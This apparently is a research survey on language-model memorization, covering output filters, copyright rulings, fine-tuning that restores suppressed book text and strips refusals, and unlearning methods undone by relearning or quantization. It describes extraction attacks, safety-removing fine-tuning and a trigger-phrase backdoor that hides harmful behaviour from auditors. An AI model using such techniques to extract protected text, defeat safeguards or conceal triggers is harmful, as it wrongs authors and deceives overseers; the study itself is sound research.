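The gap between exact and near-verbatim copying can be larger for individual passages. *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the "careless people" passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B produces the exact text 14.3% of the time, but it produces an exact or near-verbatim copy at least 71.6% of the time. The most probable version differs from the book only in ending with an ellipsis instead of a period. A filter that blocked only exact 50-token matches would stop at most about one in five of these copies.

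Larger models have more passages of this kind. In *The Great Gatsby*, the researchers found 76 sequences in Llama 2 7B that counted as extractable only if small differences were allowed, and 1,606 in Llama 2 70B. The average near-verbatim probability of those 1,606 was 8.6%. The model could not produce the exact text of 1,289 of them, because the sampling method considered only the 40 most probable tokens at each step and at least one correct token was not among them.

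Part of this gap would be easy to close with a filter that ignored spaces and punctuation, because typical differences in the *Gatsby* passages include the spacing around dashes. Shorter matching windows would catch more, but they would also block more ordinary phrases and legitimate quotations. These tests used base models, so the estimates show what an exact-match filter could miss but not how often a commercial chatbot would produce such text.

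### Why a filter protects users but not the weights

A filter has advantages over retraining. A company can add a newly reported book to the index without changing the model, and blocking a recitation does not make the model worse at mathematics or at discussing the book, as some of the ParaPO training did. The filter also helps people who would copy text unintentionally, such as a student whose essay would otherwise contain an unattributed paragraph.

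But the filter acts only after the model has produced the text. The Laboratorium (2024), a blog by the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, calls regurgitation a symptom of memorization, and the filter does not remove the memorization. The model assigns the same probabilities to the tokens of a blocked passage as before, so anyone who can run it without the filter can obtain the passage. That includes the company's own staff, anyone who steals the weights, and everyone if the company later releases them.

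A filter also has to identify what to block. This is feasible for published novels, because the company can obtain copies to compare against. It is much harder for private information, since nobody has a complete list of the addresses and medical details in a web-scale dataset. Some categories, such as phone numbers, have a recognizable format, but the format doesn't show whether a number is private or belongs to a shop.

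A filter can also mislead an evaluator. Someone testing Gemini 2.5 Pro might have mistaken its empty replies for refusals, but the model recited most of a novel once the filter stopped interfering.

### Whether the weights are a copy

If memorized text remains in the weights, the weights may count as a copy under copyright law. Two European courts reached opposite conclusions in November 2025. In a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA against OpenAI, the Munich regional court held that both the song lyrics memorized in the model and the lyrics in ChatGPT's output could infringe copyright. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in January 2026. In England, the High Court held in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025) that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. A judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", according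 to Tobitt's *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’ that fails to create* (2025). The appeal went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that the Munich court has since ruled for GEMA again, this time against the music generator Suno, which must pay damages. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared memorization in the model to an MP3 file, which also stores a song imperfectly. Output can create liability separately. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable for Gemini replies that infringe copyright.

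In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) write that American courts have not yet decided whether a model's weights are a copy of a work the model has memorized. They think that under current law judges will most likely ask whether the work is straightforward to extract, though they find this unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has previously represented AI companies, including Meta and Anthropic, in copyright cases.) Under such a test, post-training that made a novel difficult to extract without removing it from the weights might mean that the model no longer contained a copy in the legal sense, until someone found an easier way to extract it.

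## How fine-tuning brings suppressed text back

Fine-tuning a model can make suppressed text easier to extract. OpenAI and Google let customers fine-tune commercial models on their own examples without giving them the weights. Fine-tuning is the hardest of the three tests of transfer.

Nasr and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to continue text instead of replying to it. They compared two training sets of 1,000 passages, one from ordinary documents in the Pile and the other from memorized passages that their word-repetition attack had already extracted. They then prompted each model with short snippets from Wikipedia and counted the outputs containing at least 50 consecutive tokens from their web corpus, ignoring anything in the fine-tuning data.

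| Model | Before fine-tuning | After training on ordinary documents | After training on memorized passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29% | 10.23% | 23.73% |
| GPT-4 | 0.97% | 11.49% | 20.46% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.7% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 cost $3. When the researchers gave the fine-tuned model the start of memorized passages that they had kept out of the fine-tuning data, it produced the next 50 tokens exactly for more than 75% of them. Fine-tuning recovered less from Llama 2-Chat. The base model copied memorized text in 9.6% of its outputs, and the fine-tuned chat model did so at well under half that rate.

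### Writing from a plot summary

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a fine-tuned model would reproduce a book from a description of its contents rather than from a prompt containing its real text. The researchers divided books into excerpts of 300–500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each one. They then fine-tuned models to turn each summary back into the original excerpt, given the author's name and a target length. A company building a writing assistant might train a model on a similar task.

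The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.1. In one experiment, they held out one of an author's books, trained on the author's other books, and tested on the held-out one. They did this for 30 books by 15 authors. In another experiment, they trained only on Haruki Murakami's books and tested on 51 books by 32 other authors.

They scored the results with book memorization coverage, or bmc@5, which is the percentage of a book's words that the model reproduced in runs of at least five words. They calculated it in four steps:

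1. Generate 100 outputs from each summary.
2. Find every run of five or more consecutive words that also occurs anywhere in the book.
3. Remove any phrases that the summary already contained, and keep what remains only if it is still at least five words long.
4. Mark the matching words in the book, combine the marks from all outputs, and divide the number of marked words by the length of the book.

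Suppose one output matches the first six words of a ten-word sentence and another matches the last six. The score counts all ten words, although neither output contained more than six of them in a row. It does not count a four-word match.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.36 across all 81 books and never copied more than 26 consecutive words. It wrote new prose that followed the events in the summary and did not refuse the task. The table shows how GPT-4o's results changed on five of the books after training on Murakami.

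| Book | bmc@5 before | bmc@5 after | Longest copied run before | Longest copied run after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9 | 91.9 | 11 words | 394 words |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8 | 79.2 | 15 words | 467 words |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3 | 72.3 | 18 words | 425 words |
| *Beach Read* | 7.2 | 38.0 | 13 words | 17 words |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3 | 25.4 | 13 words | 15 words |

Across the three models, coverage averaged 48.5 after training on Murakami and 35.2 after training on the same author's other books. The second figure may be lower because of the choice of test books. The Murakami experiment included more bestsellers, and books with more reader ratings on Goodreads generally had higher coverage.

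### How much of the score is copying

The score compares each book with so much generated text that some five-word phrases would match by chance. A 100,000-word novel divided into 400-word excerpts, for example, would yield 25,000 outputs (100 per excerpt), or about 10 million words. To estimate how much matches by chance, Liu and colleagues compared books with what the fine-tuned models had written for unrelated books, and coverage averaged 11.1. GPT-4o's coverage before fine-tuning was lower, at 7.36, so it is not evidence of memorization.

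The true chance level is probably higher than 11.1 for a model working from the right summary, because its output will contain the right characters and events in the right order. That output will share more short phrases with the book even if the model has never seen the book. Novels published after the models' training data ended would have given a fairer estimate, but all the test books were older.

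This matters because most of the coverage comes from short runs. The table covers the experiment with Murakami. The figures in the last column are approximate because each is a share multiplied by the average coverage of 48.5.

| Length of copied run | Share of covered words | Share of the average book |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 37% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 3% |
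| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 3% |

In the average book, only about 3% of the words are in runs long enough to be unmistakable copying. The result for *Beach Read* is weak evidence of verbatim memory, because GPT-4o covered 38% of the book without matching more than 17 words in a row. A model that had learned to write more like a novelist might match nearly as much. The evidence is stronger for *Coraline*, where runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of the book, and for *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*, where they covered 43.6% of each.

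Even a high score does not mean that someone could read the book from the model's outputs. For *The Hunger Games*, the copied runs join into an unbroken stretch of 3,761 words, but no single output contained more than 467 of them in a row. To assemble the longer stretch, the researchers had to compare the outputs with the book to find which parts were correct. They also needed the book to write the summaries, which were about half as long as the excerpts. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of discoverable memorization than of extractable memorization, and is better evidence of what the weights contain than of how easily someone without the book could pirate it.

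Google's output filter still worked after fine-tuning. Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty reply that named the book it was about to copy, and the longest passage it copied from *The Hunger Games* was 76 words. The filter does not depend on the model's weights, so fine-tuning cannot remove it.

### One model at three stages

The clearest evidence that post-training hides memorized text comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released both the base model and the instruction-tuned version. Liu and colleagues tested both on the same books, then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version on Murakami and tested it on those books again.

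| Stage | bmc@5 |
|---|---|
| Base model | up to 92.0 |
| After instruction tuning | 10.5–24.5 |
| After fine-tuning on Murakami | 49.7–80.3 |

The instruction-tuned model's lowest scores were about what chance would produce. But the base model had memorized the books, and fine-tuning on another author's novels brought much of the text back, so instruction tuning had suppressed that text without removing it. The same happened with two French novels, although the fine-tuning data was entirely in English.

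The figures do not show what fraction of the text survived, because 92.0 is the base model's highest score and the other rows give ranges. The fine-tuned model may have scored lower than the base model because post-training destroyed some of the memorized text, or because fine-tuning did not fully reverse the suppression. The same ambiguity applies to Llama 2-Chat. It is also unknown whether training directly against copying, such as ParaPO, would be harder to undo.

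Liu and colleagues argue that the results matter for American copyright law. In 2025, courts ruled in two lawsuits, one against Anthropic and one against Meta, that training on books was fair use. An important factor in both rulings was the lack of evidence that the models' outputs reproduced the books.

### Did fine-tuning teach the text or reveal it?

Fine-tuning could not have taught the models the long passages. Murakami's novels do not contain 425 consecutive words of *The Handmaid's Tale*, so GPT-4o must have stored them before fine-tuning. It is less certain that the models had already stored the short runs, because fine-tuning on any novelist can teach a model phrases that are common in fiction.

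Further experiments help explain why the training worked. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the three models on the same task using either novels by Virginia Woolf, which are in the public domain, or 5,736 machine-written stories credited to an invented author. On *The Handmaid's Tale*, training on Woolf recovered about as much text as training on Murakami. Training on the machine-written stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long runs. The choice of novelist hardly mattered, since coverage was nearly the same after training on Murakami as when the researchers paired training and test authors at random.

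The researchers attribute this to pretraining, in which the models had almost certainly seen Woolf's novels but not the machine-written stories. When a model is fine-tuned to produce a page it has memorized, recalling the page is the easiest way to predict it, so fine-tuning strengthens the model's tendency to recall. Recall doesn't help predict a new page, so the tendency does not develop.

The results for GPT-3.5 fit this account. After fine-tuning on memorized passages, the model copied in more than twice as many outputs as it did after fine-tuning on ordinary documents. It also copied far more often than GPT-3.5-instruct, the related model without conversational training, which copied in 4.8% of outputs on the same test. Fine-tuning on memorized text therefore seems to do more than cancel the effects of conversational training, and may also train a model to favor text it has memorized.

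However, machine-written stories also differ from Woolf's novels in style, and the model has no associations with the invented author's name. The researchers ran this comparison on only one test book. Training on recent novels by human writers, published too late for the models to have seen them, would separate these explanations. If those novels also brought back *The Handmaid's Tale*, literary style would matter more than earlier exposure.

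The Woolf result is a problem for companies that sell fine-tuning, whichever explanation is right. Checking customers' data for copyrighted books would not have flagged Woolf's novels, because they are in the public domain.

### Retrieving a passage by its meaning

The fine-tuned models often copied a different part of the book from the one summarized. This was true of 39.9% of GPT-4o's copied runs of more than 20 words, 21.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 14.3% of DeepSeek V3.1's. For example, when DeepSeek received a summary of the butler's debate about "dignity" in *The Remains of the Day*, it reproduced a passage on the same subject from eight excerpts later. Gemini received a summary of a late passage in *The Year of Magical Thinking* about the death of Joan Didion's husband, and reproduced part of the book's opening pages.

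To test whether such cases were coincidences, Liu and colleagues used embeddings to rank all the excerpts in each book by how similar in meaning they were to the summary. The excerpt the model had copied was in the top 10% in 42.5% of cases, compared with 9.7% for an excerpt chosen at random. Neighbouring excerpts tend to share characters and events, which accounts for part of the difference. But even when the copied excerpt was more than 50 excerpts away, it was in the top 10% in 26.0% of cases.

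In the experiments on small models, recitation began from a passage's opening or a few rare words in it, which left open whether meaning alone could trigger it. Here, a description of events was often enough. Liu and colleagues conclude that models store passages as a network of associations, in which themes and authors lead to exact wording, rather than as isolated fragments.

The evidence does not fully settle whether the summaries prompt recall through their meaning or their wording. The summaries kept the characters' names and the order of the sentences, and a distinctive word such as "dignity" could have been the cue. The researchers found almost no relationship between how many words a summary shared with its excerpt and how easily the excerpt was recovered. But all the summaries were detailed, so this does not show how a vague one would perform. Replacing the names and distinctive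 words in the summaries would be a more direct test.

A model may also produce some passages whatever summary it is given. For *Midnight's Children*, 23 different summaries led to the same excerpt, in which the narrator explains who he is. The excerpt is among the most quoted in the novel, and a model might produce it just by imitating the narrator's voice.

The biography experiments found nearly the opposite. A model that had memorized one fixed biography per person usually could not retrieve a person's employer from their name. Famous novels differ because reviews, study guides and quotations describe the same scenes in many different words, which may connect the plot to the exact text. The link between coverage and popularity is consistent with this explanation. If it is correct, retrieval by meaning may work mainly for well-known works, and a private document that exists in one version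 may still be retrievable only through its own wording.

Refusal is less able to prevent copying when a model retrieves memorized text by meaning. The prompts asked for a scene in an author's style, an ordinary request for a writing tool, and contained no passage from the book for the model to continue. A user could publish a copied page without requesting or recognizing it.

### Changing the task without erasing the ability

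Learned skills can also survive training in this way. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models that had first learned mainly to count the letter *a* in a string. They then fine-tuned the models to count *b*, using strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. A model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

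After this training, the models became much worse at reporting the number of *a*s, but the ability returned when the researchers removed between 5 and 15 neurons. Simple probes could also recover this number from the models' internal states. Jain and colleagues describe the small change made by fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around the original ability. Higher learning rates, which change the weights more at each training step, sometimes altered the original computation as well, so fine-tuning does not always leave an old ability intact.

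Researchers found a similar pattern in models that write simple children's stories. They trained the models to stop including plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. For comparison, they also trained a model to include twists when its pretraining stories had never contained any. Two of the retrained models and the comparison model all started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 training steps, the retrained models had reached 44% and 56%, and the comparison model 31%. All three ended between 75% and 81%, so the evidence that the retrained models had kept the ability was how quickly they regained it. Tests of relearning after unlearning use the same reasoning.

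A language model often has to infer from a prompt what task it should do. Kotha and colleagues (2023) proposed that fine-tuning can change which task a model infers without erasing its ability to do the old one. This fits the plot-summary results well. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had already stored the original text but treated a summary as a request for new prose about the same events. Fine-tuning led it to treat the summary as a request for the original page instead.

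On this view, refusal is only one way post-training suppresses memorized text. GPT-4o never refused to write a scene, and it avoided copying because it had learned to respond to the prompt differently. This could also explain why the machine-written stories had so little effect, since they taught the models to compose new stories, which GPT-4o was already doing.

Jain and colleagues did not test memorized passages, so their work supports this explanation for books but does not establish it. A model can count letters with a single general procedure, but to recite a novel it must store tens of thousands of particular words, and small changes to the weights might permanently damage some of them.

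### Fine-tuning also weakens refusal

Fine-tuning can also remove restrictions on knowledge that a model expresses in its own words. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2-Chat 7B, then gave them 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table gives the share of answers graded 5. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary requests and helpful replies, and the models trained on each for one pass.

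| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2-Chat 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| Ten harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers used a different system prompt with each dataset. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes several other studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusal.

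The harmful answers did not have to match any training text, so post-training is fragile even when no memorized passage is involved. A later study, also led by Qi, found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. If a refusal depends on so few tokens, a small change to the weights could plausibly undo it.

But the two weaknesses may not have the same cause. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful replies weakened refusal, whereas fine-tuning on machine-written stories barely brought back *The Handmaid's Tale*. If that holds for other books, a company that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions might make it more willing to give harmful advice without making it recite novels. None of these studies measured both effects in the same model. Researchers could do so by giving harmful instructions to the models trained on Woolf and on the machine-written stories. If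 both models had become less likely to refuse but only the Woolf model recited, the two kinds of suppression would depend at least partly on different changes to the weights.

Developers can limit how much fine-tuning weakens refusal by mixing safety examples into customers' data. When Qi and colleagues added between 250 and 1,000 such examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful responses was between 19.7% and 22.1%, down from 31.8% without them but still several times the original 5.5%. The equivalent defence against copying would be to add examples in which the model receives a summary of a famous page and writes something new. The experiments with plot summaries did not include this defence.

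Testing a model after fine-tuning can also miss harmful behavior. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests only when they ended with a particular three-word phrase. Its answers received the most harmful rating on 4.2% of test instructions without the phrase, which would look nearly normal to an auditor, and on 63.3% with it. Someone could presumably use the same method to hide that a model will recite books.

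## Whether unlearning removes text or hides it

Ordinary post-training is not designed to erase memorized text, so it is unsurprising that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce a memorized book again. Unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen the text to be removed, called the forget set, while leaving everything else unchanged. A developer could achieve this exactly by filtering the forget set out of the data and repeating pretraining, but that is too expensive to do whenever an author or a patient asks for deletion. Practical methods instead train the finished model a little more.

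Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, count information as removed only if the mutual information between it and the weights is zero. For example, after a model unlearns that the World Health Organization began in 1948, its weights should not differ in any predictable way from what they would have been if the true year were 1949. The definition also applies to memorized text. If a novelist had chosen a different word, nothing in the weights after unlearning should reveal it. Nobody can measure this directly in a large model, so researchers try to recover the unlearned material instead.

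### Three unlearning algorithms

Most studies use gradient ascent, negative preference optimization or representation misdirection. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents the loss functions side by side.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by making each passage in the forget set less probable. If π(x) is the probability that the model gives to a passage *x*, the algorithm minimizes this loss, averaged over the forget set:

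ℓ(x) = log π(x)

This loss has no lower limit. The algorithm pushes just as hard to lower a passage's probability when it is already very low, and this can damage everything else the model does.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) eases off as it succeeds. It adapts the preference training behind ParaPO, but keeps only the penalty on the unwanted text:

ℓ(x) = −(2/β) log σ( −β log [π(x) / π₀(x)] )

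At the start, NPO pushes a passage's probability down as hard as gradient ascent does. If β is 0.1, the push falls to about half its initial strength once the passage is 22,000 times less likely than under the original model, and to 2% once it is 10²⁰ times less likely. For a 50-token passage, a 10²⁰-fold drop makes each token only 2.5 times less likely on average. A token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.4 can still be the most likely one at its position.

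Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains a model to replace its internal state at a chosen layer with a fixed random vector when it processes forget-set text, so later layers receive noise. A second loss term keeps the states for other text close to the originals. RMU became popular for removing hazardous knowledge, where the goal is to erase a subject rather than particular sentences. It is usually tested on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons or attacking computers.

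Gradient ascent and NPO also need a way to protect the model's other abilities. One option is to train on the retain set at the same time, which is called "gradient difference" when combined with gradient ascent. Another is to penalize changes in the model's predictions on the retain set, measured by KL divergence.

### Harry Potter and the MUSE benchmark

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. They first trained a copy of the model further on the novels to see which words became more probable, since those words were probably specific to the books. They then trained the original model to predict more generic words in their place. They tested, among other things, whether the model still expected a word like "magic" after "Harry Potter studies". They warned that such tests had limits, and released the model so that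 others could look for anything that remained.

Other researchers soon did. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the model readily described Harry, Dumbledore and Snape when asked in Russian. A machine-optimized prompt also produced one of Dumbledore's best-known lines, although that line appears on many websites.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that scores verbatim copying and factual knowledge separately. Data owners may care about either one, and a single score would not reveal cases where a method disrupts the wording but the model still knows the content.

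Researchers fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model on the *Harry Potter* novels and fan-wiki articles about them, and another on recent BBC news. The novels and part of the news were the forget sets, while the wiki articles and other news were the retain sets. Neither model had previously been trained on this material, so the researchers could also train comparison models on the retain sets alone to show how a model scores without training on the forget set.

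For the text score, they gave the model the start of a passage and measured how much of the original continuation it produced in the right order, with gaps allowed. The fact score applies the same measure to the model's answers to questions about the forget set. The "other knowledge" column gives the fact score on the retain set.

| Model | Novels: text | Novels: facts | Novels: other knowledge | News: text | News: facts | News: other knowledge |
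|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Never trained on the forget set | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.8 | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 |
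| *Who's Harry Potter?* method | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 |

Gradient ascent and NPO on their own destroyed the models. The more careful methods often affected text much more than facts. On the novels, the *Who's Harry Potter?* method reduced copying almost to the level of a model never trained on them, but the model could still answer nearly as many questions about the plot as before. NPO with retain-set training showed the same pattern on news. No method removed the facts but left the text. Copying is probably easier to suppress because a modest drop in each token's probability is enough to break a long recitation, whereas a model can express a fact in many ways.

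The model that was never trained on the novels still had a text score of 14.3, because any competent continuation shares some words with the original. A model that scores zero has therefore learned to avoid the text, which can itself reveal that the text was in its training data. Lee and colleagues found that most methods left statistical traces of this kind, making the forget set either too improbable or not improbable enough.

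Unlearning substantially damaged other knowledge. NPO with a KL penalty came close to the comparison model on the novels but lost a third of its score on the fan wiki. The wiki is a strict test of general ability because it covers the same fictional world. Losses also grew with larger forget sets and with successive deletion requests.

### Recovering text with harmless training

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether a little training on related public information could bring unlearned text back. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat until it had memorized eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then made it unlearn those paragraphs. Next, they trained it on a GPT-4-written description of Harry, Ron and Hermione that contained nothing from the paragraphs. They tested the model on 15 chunks of 80 words, giving it the first half of each.

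The relearned models reproduced clearly more of the original than the unlearned models, particularly after unlearning by gradient ascent or NPO. In one example, the model completed a sentence with all 18 original words. In another, it failed to complete the sentence but recited words from a different part of the excerpt. A summary of Hermione's school career could not have taught the model these sentences, so they must have remained in its weights. The experiment used only one excerpt and 15 prompts.

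A further experiment suggests that retraining a model on part of a memorized sequence can bring back the rest. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of common first names in which "Mark" followed "Anthony", then used unlearning until it never produced the pair. They then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". After 17 steps of retraining, the model produced the full pair every time if the original lists had contained it seven times, 23% of the time if they had contained it three times, and never if they had contained it once. If the same is true of real text, the passages a model saw most often would be the easiest to recover.

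In similar experiments, models recovered facts they had unlearned. One experiment used TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about invented authors. Researchers made Phi-1.5, a small model, unlearn ten of these authors, then retrained it on material that mentioned only one book by each. After 30 steps of retraining, it could name other books in 40% of tests. A copy of Phi-1.5 that had never been trained on the full dataset scored 0% after the same retraining, so the other titles did not come from the retraining data.

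They also tested hazardous knowledge, with GPT-4 rating written answers from 1 to 10. Gradient ascent reduced the average rating to 1.27, and relearning from general public information raised it to 6.2, close to the original level. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 24.7% after unlearning and rose to 47.8% after training on related general knowledge in English, or 43.8% after training on the equivalent in German. Training on gibberish raised it only to 25.1%. The German result suggests that the subject of the data matters more than its wording.

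### Recovering facts from unrelated facts

Retraining a model on related data may hint at the answers it is later tested on. Deeb and Roger reduced this risk by using facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of different twentieth-century events. They divided the facts into five groups of 157 and made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Relearning the year of one event should help with another only if the model still stores both and the retraining undoes a general tendency to hide them.

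They measured success with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for facts from pretraining when unlearning reduced accuracy on retained material by at most 5%. This held for gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, and for historical dates, general academic questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Even when RMU was applied much more strongly, so that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, retraining still brought most of the dates back.

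The results differed for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. Guessing among four options would give at least 25%, so little had returned. Facts from fine-tuning therefore seem easier to erase than facts from pretraining. MUSE and the experiment with *Order of the Phoenix* both used text learned by fine-tuning, so passages memorized in pretraining may be harder to remove than those results suggest.

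Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect hidden facts. They taught a model some birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy fell to 35% after unlearning and returned to 83% after retraining. The test could still miss facts that are each hidden in a different place, because retraining the model to recall one would not help it recall the others.

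### Recovering knowledge by rounding the weights

People routinely quantize models to run them on ordinary hardware, storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can undo unlearning. On the MUSE datasets, unlearning methods that protected the model's other abilities left an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after quantization to 4 bits.

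Quantization rounds each weight *w* to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ, which depends on the largest weight in a group and the number of bits *N*:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

Suppose the largest weight is 0.8 and unlearning moves another weight from 0.312 to 0.308. At 4 bits, the step is 0.1 and both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, the step is 0.00625 and they stay distinct. Unlearning usually makes small changes like this because developers use low learning rates to protect the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues tried higher learning rates, restricted to the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. This reduced the recovery, but the results depended heavily on the settings.

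*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), a later paper, allows a comparison between text and facts. It gives MUSE scores after 4-bit quantization and their change from full precision. The table treats the scores as being in MUSE's usual order, with text before facts. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO.

| Method | Novels: text | Novels: facts | News: text | News: facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
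| Gradient difference | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 29.0 | 0.3 → 7.4 | 25.3 → 47.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 → 4.7 | 0.0 → 3.5 | 0.0 → 14.6 | 0.0 → 29.4 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 0.0 → 49.2 | 23.3 → 36.0 | 6.3 → 39.4 | 51.8 → 52.2 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 → 71.3 | 0.0 → 34.0 | 8.0 → 37.6 | 45.8 → 48.8 |
| RMU | 11.1 → 8.4 | 22.4 → 11.2 | 27.2 → 21.8 | 47.8 → 36.8 |

SimNPO seemed to have erased the novels completely, but quantizing the weights brought back most of the text. With gradient difference, quantization brought back the facts from the novels but not the text. Quantization did not reverse RMU at all, but retraining easily did in Deeb and Roger's experiments, so a method can pass one test for leftover information and fail another.

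### Whether text returns more readily than facts

Unlearning usually suppresses memorized text more thoroughly than facts, but it does not seem to remove text more reliably. Part of the apparent difference between the two after quantization comes from how much unlearning had suppressed each beforehand. For example, under NPO with a KL penalty, recall of news facts could hardly rise because unlearning had barely reduced it. Facts came back in every kind of test, so the failure to remove information is clearly not limited to memorized text.

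The evidence is broader for facts than for text. Deeb and Roger tested hundreds of facts from pretraining, while the relearning experiment on text used a few paragraphs added by fine-tuning. For text, a closer equivalent of Deeb and Roger's test would be to unlearn two groups of passages memorized in pretraining, retrain the model on one group, and see whether it recites the other. Nasr and colleagues used a similar design when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on memorized passages, but that model had been through ordinary post-training, not unlearning.

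However, a successful recovery of text is easier to interpret than a correct multiple-choice answer. A model might choose the right year out of four by luck or from a clue in the question, but it will not produce 18 consecutive words of a novel that way. A failed recovery is less informative, because one wrong word can make a recitation fail even when the model still has the rest of the passage memorized, as Huang and colleagues found with supposedly unlearned models.

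### When a test teaches the answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many of these tests cannot support strong conclusions. They discuss an earlier result from Jakub Łucki and colleagues, in which RMU reduced a model's accuracy on WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning the model on five samples from the retain set raised its accuracy to 62.4%.

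The model could hardly have learned the answers to more than a thousand questions from five samples of material it was supposed to keep. Feng and colleagues accept that this case points to weak unlearning. They object more generally that researchers using relearning tests assume the new training could not have raised the score by itself, often without checking.

They tested the assumption with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors in TOFU. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on up to 500 of the questions and tested it on others. The model came out before TOFU, so it could not have known the answers, yet its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. The questions must have contained patterns that helped, perhaps in how the correct options differed from the wrong ones. A model that had forgotten the authors could improve in the same way, and a relearning test would wrongly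 count this as recovered knowledge.

Optimized prompts may also add knowledge to a model rather than recover what it already has. One attack places the same 100 tokens before every question, and these can carry about 1,500 bits. Specifying the right option for 55% of roughly 1,300 four-way questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the prompt could in principle contain those answers. Feng and colleagues optimized a prompt on a copy of an ordinary model that they had deliberately overfitted to the test questions. The prompt then raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. This shows that a prompt can add knowledge, but it doesn't establish that earlier attacks worked this way.

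How much knowledge an unlearned model appears to recover also depends on the answer format. In one of their tests, an unlearned model given an optimized prompt scored 53.9% when it picked a letter but 26.3% when it wrote the answer. Hu and colleagues saw a similar gap in a model unlearned with RMU. Relearning raised its multiple-choice accuracy from 30.9% to 48.1%, close to the original 51.8%, but raised the rating of its written answers only from 1.89 to 2.24, compared with 5.92 originally. The multiple-choice score alone would have greatly overstated how useful the model had become.

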